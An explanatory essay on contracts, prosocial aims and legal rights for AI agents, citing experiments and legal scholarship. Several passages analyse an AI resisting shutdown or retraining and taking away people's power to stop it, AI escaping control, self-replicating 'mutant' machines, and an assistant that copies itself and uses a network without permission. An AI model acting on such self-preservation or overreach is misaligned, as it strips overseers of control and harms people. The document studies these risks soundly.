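The proposed solution is to change the agents' aims. A prosocial agent values its own payoff plus a weight times everyone's total payoff. In the software project, careful work leaves the agent worse off by 1 but raises the total by 1, so an agent with a weight above 1 will be careful even when nobody can check. Huang and colleagues prove that a large enough weight makes the best outcome an equilibrium in social dilemmas like this one.

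### Experiments with prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on five language models in games where the agents chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. Contracts could cover cooperation but not effort. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and some to maximise the group's, and gave others neither instruction. In two of the three conditions, the agents could negotiate a contract before playing, but a program enforced it in only one. The table shows how often they reached the best total outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

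| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither instruction | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents with an enforced contract cooperated in 82% of games but often saved effort on whatever the contract couldn't cover. In line with the theory, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers removed the choice of effort so that a contract could cover everything.

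The middle row is more encouraging for contracts. Agents with neither instruction reached the best outcome almost 90% of the time after making an agreement that nobody enforced. Huang and colleagues estimated that four of the five models were at or close to zero in how prosocial they were by default, but that estimate used games without contracts. The models may behave selfishly when they have made no promise but still tend to keep the promises they make.

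Counting only how often agents reach the best outcome can also exaggerate the loss. In the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates too, selfish agents with an enforced contract reached the best outcome in only 32% of games but still earned 87% as much as prosocial agents without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 63% as much.

In a second experiment, five agents fished a simulated lake for up to 12 months. The lake held at most 100 tons of fish. In one version the remaining fish doubled every month, so the group could take 50 tons a month, or 600 in all, without depleting the lake. In the other version the growth rate varied at random. Across all conditions, groups of prosocial agents caught about 120 tons more than groups of selfish ones, and their lakes lasted about four months longer.

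Enforced contracts did not increase the catch. With steady growth they reduced it by about 28 tons, because agents set their limits too low and rarely renegotiated them. The agents could have written a complete contract in that version but wrote poor ones, so this failure isn't evidence for the theorem.

The prosocial fishing agents were also told that if they caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, they would "get 50 as reward". All five agents were rewarded for the same total, so their cooperation is unsurprising. We could describe this as giving the agents better aims or as changing their rewards. There may be little difference between the two for an AI system that does whatever its prompt rewards, but there is a large difference for a person, because an employer can change someone's pay but not how much that person cares about colleagues.

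### Replies to the argument

Economists have argued about incomplete contracts for decades. In 1999 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that under some conditions it doesn't matter if people can't describe future events in advance, because the contract can refer to payoffs instead. People must be able to forecast how events might affect their payoffs, and to commit not to renegotiate. Oliver Hart, John Moore and Ilya Segal replied that these conditions are often unrealistic, partly because the situations are too complex. AI agents might be better than people at forecasting payoffs and sticking to a commitment, but the agents in the fishing experiment wrote poor contracts even for a simple lake.

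Rules can also use information that a court could not. A business partner often notices careless work it couldn't prove, and can take future orders elsewhere, as the Wisconsin firms Macaulay interviewed did. Huang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt games lasted only one round, so this kind of pressure could not work. Such pressure also would not help when the partner can't tell what the agent did.

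Prosocial agents also have limits. The proof that they can reach the best outcome assumes they have enough information to identify it. An agent that cares about everyone still has to find out what everyone wants, and Anthropic's book-trading agents struggled to learn the tastes of even one person. If people exaggerate their needs to a generous agent, the designer again needs a mechanism that rewards honest reports. Altruism can also make some congestion problems worse, according to work by Ioannis Caragiannis and others that Huang and colleagues cite.

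Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, add that a system can satisfy its specification perfectly, including the values in it, and still make things worse once it interacts with other systems that adapt. In their invented example, three AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Each booking service has done what its designers asked, yet hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that developers should design institutions along with the systems.

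Prosocial agents can also be exploited. Huang and colleagues warn that even one selfish agent can cause a shared resource to collapse, and suggest agents might inspect one another's code for prosocial aims before working together. Without such a check, owners face a social dilemma when they choose their agents. In the software project, two firms with prosocial agents gain 1 each. If one firm switches to a selfish agent, it gains 2 and the other loses 1.

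## Proposals for legal identity, property and contracts for AI agents

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued in "Prefer Law To Values", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that what matters most about those we live among is that we and they accept the same law for settling disputes, so that they do not turn to "predation or revolution". He thought that if they get what they want mainly by trading for it, what they want hardly matters. This is nearly the opposite of the argument for prosocial agents, which starts from what rules can't cover. Hanson compares living with robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

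He adds a condition, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, that the robots should keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. Machines that depend on property rights in their own dealings might then hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing humans. But a ruler can protect some people's property and not others', as Philip IV did when he seized the goods of Flemish merchants but kept property law for everyone else in France.

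### What AI agents lack

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out how much an ordinary market depends on existing law. A sale requires property law, a promise to deliver next month requires contract law, and buying through a representative requires agency law, which determines when one party's actions bind another. Firms exist only because corporate law creates them.

All of this requires a legal way to tell one party from another. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames as early as the fourth century BC, partly to collect taxes and conscript soldiers. In Athens, a man had to register as a citizen in his father's village unit before he could own land or use the courts. Firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there, which makes others more willing to sign contracts with them.

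A customer can't look up an AI agent in a public register, check its past dealings or find assets in its name for a court to seize. Anyone designing such a register would have to decide how long records should last. A permanent blacklist might punish an agent for ever for an accident, while permanent good records might lead customers to favour a few established agents. Agents might also erase or fake their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Pei in which such tampering always destroys cooperation among long-lived players, but sometimes leaves it intact among players with medium-length lives.

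### The law today

As Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, American law treats an AI system as its owner's property, with no rights or duties of its own. The owner may copy, change or delete it. If the system made a deal for itself, the other side could refuse to pay, and the owner could take whatever it earned. Contracts made through software can still be valid, but they bind the people or firms using the software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, lets electronic agents form a contract that no person has reviewed.

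Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, and in 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to recognise it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause, but the European Union never created that status.

Courts and legislators have instead tried to stop firms from blaming their software. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, and the passenger brought a claim to a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. Since January 2026, a California law has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

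A 2024 European directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, much as they are for other products. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a company whose AI supplier failed to deliver.

### Who pays when an agent breaks a contract

Suppose a hotel pays an AI agent 10,000 in advance for a booking system. The agent spends the money on another project and delivers nothing, so the hotel has to pay a second supplier 14,000. The hotel needs 14,000 in damages to end up where the contract would have left it, with a booking system for 10,000. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to hold someone liable for these damages.

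On one route, a registered human or firm is accountable for everything the agent does.

1. Before the agent can make contracts, a person or firm registers as its owner.
2. The hotel looks up the owner and sues.
3. The court orders the owner to pay 14,000, even if the owner had never heard of the hotel.

The last step goes beyond ordinary law, since few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who acts through a representative is usually liable only for acts within the authority they gave the representative, or seemed to give. An instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" puts little limit on that authority.

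The other route treats the agent like a corporation.

1. The agent registers in its own name and holds assets that a court can seize.
2. The hotel sues the agent.
3. The court takes what it can from the agent's account. If the account holds only 9,000, the hotel bears the other 5,000 itself.

The routes also differ in who gains when the agent keeps its promises.

| | Registered owner answers | Agent answers for itself |
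|---|---|---|
| Agent fails to deliver | Owner pays 14,000 | Agent pays 9,000 and hotel loses 5,000 |
| Agent delivers but hotel refuses to pay | Owner sues and keeps the money | Agent sues and keeps the money |
| Who has a reason to prevent a breach | The owner, who may not see it coming | The agent, if it has a use for the money |

A minimum balance or compulsory insurance could cover the missing 5,000, though it would exclude agents with no one to back them. The law could also combine the two approaches, so that the agent pays first and the owner sometimes pays as well.

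### Which agent was it?

Both routes assume that the hotel knows which agent it dealt with. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an imagined case set in 2030 to show how hard that could be. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small agents to inspect nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent whose name is on the decision. Even the number of suspects is unclear. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

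Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. Thin identity connects each action to a human who can be sued. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with consistent aims, so that a penalty falls on the unit that chose the harmful act. They think the law needs both, because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. If a shop worker murders someone, it may make sense to sue the shop, but a legal system that could punish only the shop would leave the worker unpunished, even though the worker was best placed to prevent the crime.

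Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. A contract or payment has no legal effect unless it carries the company's digital certificate. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can delegate limited powers to other systems. Because the company must have identifiable human owners, each of its actions can be traced to them. In the hotel's case, the A-corp would pay damages from its own assets, and its owners might also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the breach.

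Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. An AI manager that shares control with a system whose aims differ from its own may lose the company's money and computing power. Companies whose managers often make this mistake will fail, and the survivors should behave consistently enough to respond to fines. This argument is theoretical, however, and the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Such businesses might also move to the least regulated country. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require businesses to follow A-corp rules in order to access American markets and computing power.

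The law must also specify what a new copy inherits. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market where 16 planning agents and 16 exact copies of their planning skill were available for 64 tasks. The technical work was identical under three sets of rules, but who owed the work and who received the money depended on the rules. Here is how each set would apply to the hotel's contract if a copy took on the job.

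| Legal status of the copy | Who owes the hotel the work | Who would receive the payment |
|---|---|---|
| New independent supplier | The copy | The copy |
| Capacity licensed by the original | A temporary agent with no account | The original |
| Successor to the original | The original and its copies jointly | Whichever of them does the work |

Under the licensing rule, the hotel's claim could be against an entity with no money. Under the succession rule, copies inherit the original's duty but not its bank balance, so the hotel might have several debtors and still not get paid. Every task in the simulation succeeded, so the simulation did not test what happens when one fails.

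### A game between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems property could prevent a war between people and AI, as well as let people sue AI systems. They consider systems that are roughly as capable as people, have aims people don't share, and can plan. In their game, people "attack" by shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI attacks by permanently removing people's power to stop it. The first number in each cell is people's payoff and the second is the AI's.

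| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides, like polluting in the river example, although both would prefer peace. If the AI's aims overlap with those of the company that owns it by 40%, the company would rather replace it with a system whose aims overlap by 80%. The AI has a reason to resist because it can't pursue its aims after a shutdown, and each side does better by striking first.

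Salib and Goldstein reject three simpler remedies. Threatening the AI with penalties adds little if it already expects deletion. A right not to be switched off would help the AI only at people's expense, so the AI could not trust them to keep respecting it. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

Courts can enforce small contracts, though. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each side gains 3 from every completed exchange, while a side that cheats has to pay damages and ends up with only 2. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained just over 5,000, more than it could win by attacking. For this to work, AI systems must have some of the rights that corporations already have. They must be able to own what they earn, or people could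 confiscate it, and to sue over deliberate damage, or people could get what they want by threatening them.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People trade** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Attacking is no longer dominant, but it is still the best reply to an attack, so the new game has two Nash equilibria. Each side's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to trade. If each side chooses once, trading becomes the better choice at these probabilities.

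| Value of trading to each side | Chance that the other side will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

At 1,667 exchanges, then, a tiny doubt about the other side is enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and people could profit by exploiting them. Giving up that profit would show that people intend to trade.

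The figure of 1,667 also depends on the assumption that both sides care as much about later exchanges as about the next one. Salib and Goldstein write that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true only of very patient players. If each side values the next exchange at 99.9% of the current one, even endless trade is worth only 3,000. It is worth 5,000 only if that percentage is at least 99.94%. A player who values next year's income at about 80% of this year's is patient enough if exchanges happen daily, but almost nobody would be if they happened once a year. The case for peace therefore depends on trade being frequent, or valuable compared with what a winner could seize.

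Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade can promote peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of these conflicts had similar abilities, which may not be true of people and AI systems for long.

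### Separate markets and equal budgets

Property and contracts can make trade possible but leave most of the gains with whoever owns the best agents. They also let trouble among agents spread quickly. Automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which Hadfield and Koh say wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests designing markets specifically for AI agents to address both problems.

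Tomašev and colleagues call such a set of linked markets a "sandbox economy". Agents could pay one another in their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash in the sandbox would do less damage to the wider economy. A completely sealed market would be useless, because nothing produced there could reach anyone. They expect an open agent economy to emerge by default, since no single company or government can decide how separate it will be.

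One proposal for sharing resources fairly is based on an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user receives the same amount of agent currency, and the users' agents bid for computing power, data and priority in queues. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and an auction offers ten hours of computing and ten priority places, with each hour and each place selling for 10 credits. One user mainly wants computing time and the other mainly wants priority. Each buys ten of what they want, and neither would swap with the other. Credits can also settle conflicts. If two agents are trying to book the same holiday apartment, one can give way in return for credits and later spend them on something its user wants more.

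Agents with equal budgets can still differ in how well they spend them. In Project Deal everyone had $100, yet people with the stronger model got better prices. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that an auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one bidding for them.

### Objections and replies

A fine can't deter an agent that has nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI system needs computing power for almost any aim, so it will want to protect the assets that pay for it. This works less well if the agent expects deletion tomorrow or has almost finished its only task, because, like a merchant in a known final season, it has little future to protect. A deposit would still compensate the hotel, even if it didn't deter the agent.

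Legal personhood could also help owners escape blame. Suppose an owner gives an agent 1,000 and has it pursue a deal with an even chance of earning 10,000 or causing 20,000 in damage. On average the deal loses 5,000. But if the owner can lose only the 1,000, their average gain is 4,500, and the victims bear most of the damage. Owners can also hide behind large numbers of agents, since starting a new copy is far easier than setting up a new company. A-corps would address this by requiring named owners, but they would address the reckless deal only if a court could find that the owner should have prevented it, which is harder when nobody fully understands why the agent acted as it did.

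These proposals would not restrain an AI strong enough to ignore courts. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer a settlement that gives them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 95%, it would expect 76% and people would expect 4%. A settlement would still be possible, but the AI could insist on one that left people with little more than 4%. If the AI were certain to win at no cost, it would not need to settle. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make no difference against such a system.

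They think AI systems would have to become extremely powerful before this happened, because even a system that is better than people at everything could gain by hiring them. They compare such a system to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 of work by doing them, so she is better off paying a slower accountant $300. But people might not earn enough to live on. If AI systems ran short of energy that people also need, the energy required to keep people alive might be worth more to those systems than human work.

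Rights could even speed up the process by letting an AI system buy the means to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to these rights. AI systems could not buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the system escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They would also withhold any right to privacy or to reproduce freely. These limits work only while courts can enforce them, so regulators would have to notice a violation before the system became too strong to punish.

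The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model a different problem, which can arise without anyone breaking a law. Hadfield and Koh describe the model in a September 2025 draft of their chapter. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to produce more than one replacement each, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from the rest. Prices then fail to direct resources to the machines that serve people. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

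A small difference in reproduction rates can grow large over many generations. Suppose 99 machines each make one replacement per generation, while one mutant and its descendants each make 1.1. If only 100 machines can run at once and each has the same chance of a place, mutants are a majority after 50 generations and more than 99% after 100. Even if the law protected their property well, Hanson's retirees could find nothing to buy.

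Registers, inspections and limits on copying could help by making mutants easier to identify. But in the model, the problem remains if detection is imperfect, and mutants have an incentive to look like ordinary machines. Competition between A-corps might not help either. Arbel and colleagues expect it to favour companies that look after their money and computing power, but a company could do that without producing anything people want.
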